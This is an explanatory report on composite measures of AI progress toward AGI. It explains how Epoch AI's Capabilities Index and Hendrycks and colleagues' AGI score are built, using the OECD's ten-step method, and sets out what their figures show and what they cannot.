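# Single-number measures of progress toward AGI: how they are built and what they show

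## What these gauges are and how a composite index is made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all mental tasks. Researchers disagree about which people should set the standard, which tasks count and whether the machine needs a body, which is partly why they disagree about how near AGI is. Several groups and at least one individual nevertheless publish single figures, offered as measures of general capability, progress toward AGI or danger. This report calls any such figure a "gauge".

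Four such gauges were available in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic. That number is a position on a scale with no upper limit, like a chess rating. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an "AGI score" of 57%, the share of marks it earned on a list of mental abilities where full marks would, by definition, be AGI. Alan Thompson, who advises companies and governments on AI, had the percentage on his web page *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* at 99%, which is his own estimate of how far the whole field has progressed toward AGI. The business school IMD runs the *AI Safety Clock*, which expresses a judgement of risk as a time of day, with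 midnight standing for the point where AI outside human control could do significant harm. IMD (2026) moved the clock to 18 minutes to midnight in March, and its web page still showed that setting in early September.

The two percentages are not on the same scale. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard and exclude physical skills, while Thompson uses the median human and includes physical skills such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture. Thompson also counts an ability as achieved once any system has shown it, whereas the 57% is the score of a single model from 2025. Epoch AI says an absolute ECI value means nothing by itself. It fixed the scale by setting an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is therefore 24 points above GPT-5's, slightly more than the 20 points between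 the two anchors.

Much of the evidence behind such figures comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for instance 300 programming problems with a point for each one solved. Models of quite different ability get almost the same score near 0% or near 100%, so a benchmark is only useful for comparing models that score in between. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score near the maximum, which usually takes one to three years according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. This makes it hard to find a benchmark that was run on both a 2023 model and a 2026 model and still separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, addresses this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The result is a composite index, which is one number computed from several separate measurements, or indicators.

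### Ten steps, with two invented models

Statisticians were arguing about composite indices long before anyone built one for AI. Their best-known manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes how to rank countries on matters like competitiveness or innovation, but every step can also be applied to AI models.

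Suppose an engineering office wants one number for how useful an AI model would be to it. The office is comparing two models on three benchmarks: a maths test, a coding test, and a rating that goes up whenever human judges prefer a model's answer to another model's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths test (% correct) | 90 | 60 |
| Coding test (% solved) | 40 | 70 |
| Judges' rating (points) | 1,200 | 1,300 |
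| Judges' rating on a scale of 0 to 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Average of the three percentages | 56.7 | 63.3 |

The first of the ten steps is a theoretical framework, in which the builder defines what the index measures and what its parts are. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and a builder without a definition ends up measuring whatever the available tests cover. The office has chosen calculation, programming and answering questions from staff as its parts. A good framework can also supply the weights. Economic theory does this for gross domestic product, where relative prices determine how much a haircut counts compared with a car. An index of AI abilities has no market prices to determine how much programming counts compared with memory.

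The next step is to choose the indicators. The builder checks each candidate for relevance, quality and coverage, and uses a proxy for anything that can't be measured directly. Without these checks, bad data go straight into the result. The authors object in particular to indices that mix inputs with outputs. An innovation index that counts research spending alongside new products rewards a country for spending. An AI index would do the same if it gave a model credit for the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rules this out for the ECI, which uses only benchmark scores as data.

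Step three is to handle missing data, either by dropping incomplete cases or by estimating the absent values. The choice can change which model ranks first. If nobody had run B on the coding test, the office might drop that test for both models, and A would lead by 65 to 60. If it gave B the average of its two other scores, B would lead by 60 to 56.7. The problem is worse when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, as when high earners decline to state their income, and the OECD handbook warns that no statistical test can detect this. AI developers choose which scores to publish, and Epoch AI concedes that they may choose flattering ones. To reduce this bias, it runs its own evaluations and gathers results from independent leaderboards.

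The fourth step, multivariate analysis, examines how the indicators vary together across all the cases. A builder who skips it may count one ability twice under two names. But statistics alone can't settle whether two indicators measure the same thing. In one index of "e-business readiness", the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the authors leave open whether those are one thing or two. The office can't take this step because it has only two models, and any two benchmarks on which their scores differ will correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively.

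Normalisation puts indicators with different units on a common scale. Without it, the office would be averaging 90, 40 and 1,200, and the judges' rating would dominate the result. A common method, min-max, subtracts the lowest value in the range and divides by the width of the range. If ratings run from 1,000 to 1,500, model A gets (1,200 − 1,000) ÷ 500, or 40 on a scale of 100, and B gets 60. However, extreme values set the scale. If a new model has a rating of 2,000, A's normalised rating falls to 20 and B's to 30. Their averages drop to 50 and 53.3, though neither model has changed. This is a serious defect in a gauge meant to show progress over time, and a builder can avoid it by keeping the end points fixed.

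The sixth step, weighting and aggregation, combines the scaled scores into one number. With equal weights and a plain average, A gets (90 + 40 + 40) ÷ 3 = 56.7 and B gets (60 + 70 + 60) ÷ 3 = 63.3. Using equal weights, even by default, means treating every indicator as worth the same, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* describes weights as value judgements whichever method produces them. A plain average also assumes that A's high mark in maths can make up, point for point, for its low mark in coding, which statisticians call compensation. The geometric mean (multiply the three scores and take the cube root) allows less compensation, so A falls to 52.4 while B falls only to 63.2.

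The builder should then test how much the result depends on the method. In a robustness and sensitivity analysis, the builder repeats the calculation with other indicators, weights and formulas, and reports how far the scores and ranks shift and which choice shifts them most. Without this analysis, readers will mistake an effect of the method for a fact about the models. The office would learn that B still leads under the geometric mean, but that A leads by 65 to 62.5 if maths counts double.

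Step eight breaks the total back down into its parts so that readers can see what drives it. Without this step, two very different profiles can look nearly equal. The handbook's running example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index on which Finland scored 74 and Japan 70. Finland scored 19 on patents and 86 on internet use, while Japan scored 100 and 21. Similarly, GPT-5's 57% includes a zero for storing new long-term memories. If the engineers mostly need calculations, they should buy A regardless of the average.

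The ninth step is to examine links to other variables, by comparing the index with an outside measure that should rise and fall with it. Without this check, an index may be internally consistent and still have no bearing on anything people care about. Among OECD countries, the Technology Achievement Index accounted for about half of the variation in income per head (r² = 0.47), with oil-rich Norway a clear outlier. The builder must first remove any component the two measures share, because an index that includes income will correlate with income whatever else is in it. For the ECI, one outside check comes from Epoch AI itself. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Because all six fell short, the result can't show whether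 the ECI ranks them correctly, but it does show that a model can have a record score and still fall short at an actual job.

The last step is choosing a table, chart or image to present the number. Builders who neglect this step end up implying things that the data don't support. A percentage suggests that the distance to the endpoint is known, and a clock face suggests that the endpoint is coming. Epoch AI's own scale is abstract, so it sensibly provides a chart that converts any ECI value into the expected score on each benchmark.

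### What composites are good and bad for

The OECD account of composite indices lists their benefits without promoting the method. By this account, a composite can summarise a complex reality for decision-makers and is easier to interpret than many separate indicators. It can also track progress over time. It reduces the visible size of a data set without discarding the underlying data, or fits more information into the same space. It helps users compare complicated things, gives journalists and officials a basis for a story, puts performance at the centre of policy debate, and makes it easier to inform the public and hold governments to account.

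They also list six dangers. A composite may mislead people if it is badly built or misinterpreted. Readers may draw simplistic conclusions from it. People may misuse it to support a policy they already wanted, especially if they can hide how it works. The choice of indicators and weights may become a political dispute. The total may hide serious failings in one dimension, and policy may go wrong if the builder ignored whatever was hard to measure.

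Careful work and openness reduce most of these problems, but even a well-made composite can be read simplistically or lead to quarrels over its weights. The authors ask for transparency throughout and describe a composite as a way to start a discussion. They don't try to settle whether composites are worth having.

### Thermometers and baskets

Two indices built through the same ten steps can still be different kinds of index. One kind, the latent-trait index, treats its indicators as symptoms of one hidden quantity and estimates that quantity statistically. A thermometer works on the same principle. The height of its liquid is useful to know because a hidden quantity, temperature, causes it, and a second thermometer of another make should agree with the first. The ECI is a latent-trait index. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and says that it aims to measure a broad underlying capability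 that is useful across many tasks.

An index is definitional if its components and weights define what it measures. A consumer price index is one example. Statisticians chose to include bread and rent, and no hidden common factor makes their prices rise together. Removing rent would create a different index, whereas removing one good thermometer from a room doesn't change the temperature. The AGI score is also definitional. Its ten components come from a theory that psychologists built by studying how people's test results correlate, but the total is a sum in which each component was simply assigned a weight of 10%.

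Whether an index is a basket or a thermometer determines what evidence its builder needs. In the invented example, A wins at maths and B at coding. For a basket, that is simply a fact about the two models. It is awkward for a thermometer, or latent-trait index, because if one hidden ability drove both scores, the same model should tend to win twice. The builder must either attribute the disagreement to noise or admit a second quantity. Correlation between indicators looks like double counting in a basket, but the builder of a latent-trait index hopes to find it. That builder has to show that scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together, that the estimate holds when one benchmark is dropped, and that it predicts results on tests outside the index. This evidence would not help Hendrycks and colleagues much, because they have to show that their list of abilities is complete, that equal weights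 are defensible and that each test measures the ability it stands for. The OECD handbook mentions the problem, which psychologists discuss in terms of effect indicators and cause indicators, but leaves it for a future edition.

Thompson's countdown and IMD's clock are judgments, made without a fixed formula, rather than direct measurements or composite indices. Thompson reads the news of each new robot or model and decides whether to change his percentage. IMD collects data from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds in a dashboard, then combines the numbers with qualitative insight and expert opinion. Support for such figures therefore has to come from whether the judges commit to criteria in advance, and whether other competent people with the same material would have reached a figure close to 99% or 18 minutes.

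## The case for estimating one underlying capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's case for a latent-trait index starts from the observation that any one benchmark is useful only briefly. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by three researchers from Epoch AI and two from Google DeepMind, gives both examples and argues that tracking AI over several years therefore requires combining many tests into one scale.

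Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. Suppose an old model scores 30% on a medium test and a newer one scores 70%. On a hard test, the newer model scores 20% and a third model scores 60%. The old and third models have no test in common, but comparing each with the newer model ranks all three and gives a rough idea of the distances between them. Educational testers developed item response theory (IRT) to make the same kind of comparison between students who had taken different exams. Links between benchmarks are valuable because most of the table of scores is empty. The 2025 paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a full table.

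The paper behind the index acknowledges that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's abilities. Hardly anyone had tried combining benchmarks, so the researchers started with the simplest version to see whether the results would be informative. They offer two signs that they were. The ranking broadly matches users' experience, with GPT-5 above o3, for instance. And when they combined the scores with data on computing power, they found that developers needed about six times less of it each year to reach the same capability, which is in line with earlier research. Neither sign is strong, because almost any sensible average would put GPT-5 above o3, and the estimate of six could be anything from one to fifty depending on which family of models they used.

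A better argument for the method is that its only data are benchmark scores, so a steady rise in estimated capability cannot come from an assumed trend. The method also needs little new data or computing time. Leaderboards based on human votes need people to vote, and researchers who grade AI by the length of the tasks it can finish have to time people on those tasks. Epoch AI combines results that mostly exist already, and the 2025 fit took a few seconds.

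Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the paper. Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the index itself is an independent product and that Epoch AI holds all the rights to it.

### The formula

In the ECI, every AI model has one number, its capability, and every benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. Together they give the score the model should get, as a fraction between 0 and 1:

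expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

For a given benchmark, a model's expected score depends only on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The score follows an S-shaped curve, from near 0% when capability is far below difficulty, through 50% when the two are equal, to near 100% when capability is far above. The slope sets how fast the score rises through the middle of the curve, and it depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The curve is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do most of the others, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

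Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. Multiplying this gap by each slope gives 0.37 for WeirdML and 0.97 for ARC-AGI, which the formula converts to expected scores of 59% and 72%. Repeating the calculation for higher ECI values shows how benchmarks saturate.

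| ECI of the model | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | 99.8% |
| 184 (a hypothetical model) | 96% | 99.97% |

An increase in ECI from 174 to 184 would add about five percentage points to a model's score on WeirdML but only about 0.2 points on ARC-AGI, far too little to notice. ARC-AGI was excellent for separating models of similar capability while they were in its range. But a model needs to gain only about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. The best models have recently gained roughly 14 ECI points a year, and at that pace ARC-AGI would be useful for less than a year and WeirdML for about two and a half.

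*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the same curves, quantifies the lost precision. In its simplified version of the index, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath places a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while a score of 95% places it at 176, give or take 4. The essay warns against taking the individual curves too seriously, but any S-shaped curve loses precision where it is nearly flat, because a small error in the score there becomes a large error in the estimated capability.

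At the index's launch, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called it "saturation-proof", because comparisons can continue after individual benchmarks saturate. That is right as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks and running them on the best models. If they stopped, the ECI would still produce a number for each new model, but the number would become steadily less precise.

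### What a point means

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also changes no prediction. Whoever builds the index therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, just as the freezing and boiling points of water were used to define the Celsius scale.

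The 2025 paper set its scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that raw scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The published index rescales the raw results linearly so that those two models score 130 and 150, which makes one raw unit equal to about 24 index points. Because Epoch AI fixes these two scores, they have no uncertainty, and the interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them.

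Ratios of index scores are meaningless, as they are for Celsius temperatures. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Gaps between scores can be compared, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* even calls the scale linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150.

Under the ECI formula, ten more points multiply a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about eight, wherever the model starts. The odds are the share of marks it wins divided by the share it loses. A model that starts at 50%, where the odds are one to one, reaches 89% with ten more points and 98.5% with another ten. The second gain is much smaller in percentage points, though both multiply the odds by the same factor.

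Other things people care about needn't rise in a straight line with the index. When the ECI launched, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete. The claim of linearity also has a weakness, because the equal spacing comes from the choice of this particular S-curve. A statistician could stretch the top of the scale, redraw the curves to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The models would stay in the same order, but a statement such as "progress has doubled in speed" might not hold.

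### From least squares to a range of plausible values

The 2025 paper estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by regularised least squares. A program adjusts the numbers to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty for large values. The curve only reaches 100% at infinity, so without the penalty a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would have no finite best estimate of its capability.

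Least squares gives one best value for each model but little indication of how far off it could be. The error bars in the 2025 paper show how far a model's estimated capability can move before the fit gets 5% worse, a range that doesn't correspond to any stated probability. By September 2026 Epoch AI was publishing 90% intervals, which it calculated by repeating the fit on 500 random resamples of the data.

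Epoch AI then replaced the method with a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly. The Epoch AI staff page for Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index, dates the report to 4 November 2026.

The Bayesian fit starts with every capability within a wide range equally plausible. It then weights each combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes by how well it accounts for the scores, and draws several thousand combinations in proportion to that weight. A model's ECI is the average of its values across the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Each draw contains a value for every model, so the probability that one model is ahead of another is the share of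 draws in which its value is higher. The two models' intervals don't give this probability, because they may overlap even when one model is ahead in nearly every draw.

The new fit also models noise explicitly. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the noise is largest for scores around 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. That seems reasonable, since a model that can do nearly everything on a test has little room to vary. But it makes scores near the top count for more than they would if noise were constant. In the sensor essay, which assumes constant noise, moving from a score of 50% to 95% makes the estimate about five times less precise. In the new fit, the same move makes it only a little over two times less precise.

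This method's noise distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. Two weeks after the switch, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this cutoff. This is plausible, because a score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI curve corresponds to an ECI of about 178, while 99% corresponds to about 167. The effect on a published ECI should be smaller, because the fit weighs each score against many others. But perfect scores are most common among the best models, so the cutoff matters most for record-high ECIs.

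A stricter entry rule gives some protection. The 2025 paper included any model with at least four benchmark scores, but the current rule requires four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for guessing and errors. Four scores of 99% would set only a lower bound on a model's capability, while four scores in the middle of the range bound it from above and below. Once a model qualifies, the fit uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

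### Why old scores move

A model can gain or lose ECI points without anyone testing it again. All the estimates come from one joint fit, so a new result for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the estimated capability of every other model that took the test. This is especially likely for new and very hard benchmarks. When every model so far has scored near zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the fit then tends to overestimate the difficulty. Once better models are tested, the estimated difficulty falls, and an old score of 10% implies less capability than it did before. New results for the two anchor models have an even wider effect. If GPT-5 did badly on a new test, Epoch AI would still hold its score at 150, and the scores of other models would change instead.

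Some of these shifts have been larger than the slight ones Epoch AI's FAQ describes. An early Epoch AI snapshot, from when the index covered 147 models, can be compared with the scores of September 2026.

| Model | Early snapshot | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 |

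Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost four points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the early snapshot but one point behind it in the later index. New data explain only part of this change, because the scoring method also changed. The early snapshot gave each setting of a model its own ECI, such as a version with more thinking time, and the figures above are for the best setting of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The later index takes a model's highest score on each benchmark from any setting. Both methods are defensible, but the ranking of these two models reversed between 2025 and 2026, so an ECI value is incomplete without a date.

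### How fast the best models are improving

The 2025 paper found that, among models that were the most capable at their release, capability rose by 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At 24 ECI points per raw unit, it is about 13 points, though the conversion is approximate because the scale has changed with each new fit.

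The authors also tested whether progress had sped up. They used a program to choose the date at which the trend line should bend. It chose April 2024, with capability rising 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just short of the factor of two that they had set as the threshold for a detection. On artificial data, the procedure usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the series that had none. The authors therefore recommend using it to prompt further investigation, alongside other evidence.

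Later data have made the acceleration much more convincing. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to two groups of record-setting models. Models without extended reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved by 14 points a year since they first appeared in September 2024. The lines were fitted to only ten and thirteen models respectively, but the difference between the two rates is large, and the reasoning trend had by then held for almost two years.

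Rankings near the top are much less certain than the trend. These were the four highest scores in Epoch AI's data on 1 September:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The four scores span less than a point and a half, but each interval is about six points wide, so the scores don't show which of the four was best. Scores are more precise near the anchors. GPT-5.1, less than half a point from GPT-5, had an interval barely two points wide. LLaMA-65B, a Meta model from early 2023 that scored much further away, had an interval more than twelve points wide.

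In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record with a clearer lead, scoring 174 against the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the intervals around these two scores are about as wide as those in September, and the errors are independent, the probability that Claude Fable 5.2 has the higher capability is roughly 96%. Five points is a little over four months of progress at the recent rate, so a rival could close the gap with its next release.

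Bogaart and colleagues point out that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Epoch AI's September projection for the second week of November was 168, with a 90% range from about 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of that range. This would be stronger evidence of a further acceleration if the method had stayed the same. Epoch AI switched to the Bayesian fit between September and November, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 over the same period, although the model itself had not changed. New benchmark results may also have contributed to that rise. Some of the six points by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the projection could have the same causes. The safest test would be to fit the new method to the entire history and measure the trend again.

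### Choosing the benchmarks

Fitting a latent-trait index estimates how informative each score is, so nobody has to assign weights by hand, but someone still has to choose the tests. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, then adds older ones to extend the scale downwards. Its *Included benchmarks* page lists 59, with ECI scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for 14. It excludes models from before 2023 because they have too few results. It also excludes leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head votes, since the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

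Epoch AI first corrects some of the scores. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the results to make 25% count as zero. A score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) ÷ 75, or 60%. It also lowers the maximum score when it knows that a test contains mistakes. In the first version of FrontierMath, one of the index's most demanding tests, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers had errors, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum.

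Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards report results whether or not they are flattering, which is a fairly persuasive answer to the worry that developers cherry-pick their scores. The list of benchmarks supports this answer, since nearly all of the 14 that depend on developers' reports are old tests such as WinoGrande, on which the best current models would score close to 100%. Any inflation in those scores mostly affects models from 2023 and 2024, though it could still distort the trend by making the starting point look too high.

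Epoch AI has a weaker answer to developers training models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Running the tests independently doesn't help, because the models really do achieve the inflated scores. Epoch AI concedes that the index may overestimate such models. It also notes on the index page that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates the lead of closed models.

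The choice of tests also reintroduces weights implicitly. IRT normally uses answers to individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only a total score, so Epoch AI uses totals. The 2025 paper acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double the weight of its contents without adding information. The paper also says that its selection of benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. The current list counts the easier and harder tiers of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks and includes several other mathematics tests.

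With more software engineering tests and fewer mathematics tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index could have ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first in September 2026 without any change in method. Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra first with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164. It also calculates versions of the index from mathematics tests alone and from software engineering tests alone. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

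## The case for defining the components and averaging them: the AGI score and benchmark averages

Nothing on the ECI's scale marks AGI, so a score of 174 doesn't show how far a model is from it. Measuring that distance requires a definition of AGI, which Hendrycks and colleagues try to provide. They argue that debates about AGI are unproductive because people shift the criteria each time a machine masters something that had seemed to require human intelligence. They propose writing down a definition, splitting it into abilities, testing each ability separately and adding up the scores. Critics can still reject the total, but they have to say which ability is missing from the list or which test is too easy.

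Under their definition, an AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth, so a brilliant specialist doesn't qualify. Because the standard is a single person, an AGI doesn't have to know both tax law and heart surgery. It doesn't have to make money either, and they point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They don't offer the score as a direct forecast of automation.

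A low AGI score does not mean that an AI is safe. The paper lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic virus and one that can do all AI research without human help.

### A list of abilities from psychology

Turning the definition into tests requires a list of what well-educated adults can do. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges human abilities in layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples, within each broad one.

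Psychologists arrived at these layers through factor analysis. They give many different tests to a large group of people and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. People with a large vocabulary tend to do well on general knowledge, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at mazes. The correlation between vocabulary and mazes is weaker. Psychologists then look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce this pattern.

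A test's "loading" on a factor is how strongly the test correlates with that factor. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on a verbal factor and general knowledge has one of 0.7. If the two tests have nothing else in common, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analyst looks for the loadings that predict correlations as close as possible to the real ones. The factors also correlate with one another, and applying the same analysis to those correlations produces the general factor at the top.

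Psychologists have repeated this work for over a century with different collections of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and note that publishers have revised almost all the major clinical intelligence tests to follow it. This history is some evidence that the list of components is complete, and much stronger evidence than AI researchers would have for a list drawn from existing benchmarks.

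The authors adapt the theory into ten domains and give each one 10% of the marks.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to understanding long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
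| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned method | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
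| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%.

### One domain, down to its puzzles

The domain of on-the-spot reasoning, for example, has ten marks across five narrow abilities: four for induction (finding a rule from examples), two for deduction, two for theory of mind, one for planning and one for adaptation.

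The sample deduction question concerns a group of friends. Everyone in the group who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms Lin is from Shanghai. David knows both, so he must be from Shanghai and have a master's degree. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe. In the sample question, Mary takes a can of crisps to the till, and the model has to judge whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy.

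The planning example is harder. A traveller has 14 days for three cities and wants four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, which makes 16. Only London has direct flights to the other two cities, and a friend will be in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The plan works if each travel day counts for both cities, with Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

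The AGI score tests adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have long given to patients. The test-taker sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which of these is the rule, and hears only "right" or "wrong" after each card. The examiner then changes the rule without warning. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten for the whole domain, with zero for adaptation, half marks for induction and full marks for the other three abilities. GPT-4 scored zero out of ten.

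A model can solve all of these examples and still fail, because they only illustrate the tasks. By design, the definition has no fixed set of questions with an answer key. Graders are meant to use the best tests available at the time, and to reword questions in case a model memorised the answers during training. This protects the definition from saturation, because graders can replace a test that has become too easy without changing what is being measured.

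The drawback is that two graders can give the same model different scores. The authors accept this and invite others to publish their own estimates. Marks come in whole percentage points, so a grader who gave GPT-5 full marks for induction would raise its total by two points. Disagreements of this size would be far too small to erase the 30-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they might erase a three-point difference between two rival models.

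### What the profile shows about distance

Twelve of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 come from seeing and hearing: six from auditory processing, four from visual processing, and two from the parts of working memory that involve images or more than one sense. The graded version of GPT-4 could not process images or audio. The other 18 points come from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge. Scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not improve.

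The AGI score may not keep rising at the rate it did between March 2023 (27%) and August 2025 (57%), which would take it to 100% in early 2029. GPT-5 had already reached the maximum in mathematics and in reading and writing, so these domains can't raise the score any further. Of the 43 points it still lacked, 23 were in the three domains with no improvement since GPT-4. The remaining points could take much longer than the past rate suggests, or much less time if somebody finds a good way to give models long-term memory. "A Definition of AGI", published in October 2025, gives no date for reaching 100% and says only that it was unlikely within a year.

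"A Definition of AGI" calls the uneven profile "jagged" and warns that the total score can mislead. A model that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. The paper therefore recommends publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. It also compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If that comparison is right, adding up the scores is a strange way to measure a mind's power, because high scores in some domains can make up for a very low score in another.

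The 57% score also can't show where AI stood at the end of 2026, because in August of that year the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still had results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Capped averages

Each domain has a maximum of ten marks, which limits how much strength in one domain can offset weakness in others. It also means the total doesn't measure ability beyond the level that earns full marks. GPT-5 already has ten out of ten for mathematics, so a model that proves new theorems would score no higher in that domain than one that can do the calculus questions.

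The website AGI.CLOCK applies a cap more openly. It tracks six benchmarks, divides the best AI score on each by a human expert's score, and counts any result above 100% as 100%. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the best AI score was 91.6% and the human score was 78%, so the site counts a ratio of 117% as 100%. On FrontierMath, the scores were 47.6% and 5%, and the site also counts this ratio of more than 900% as 100%.

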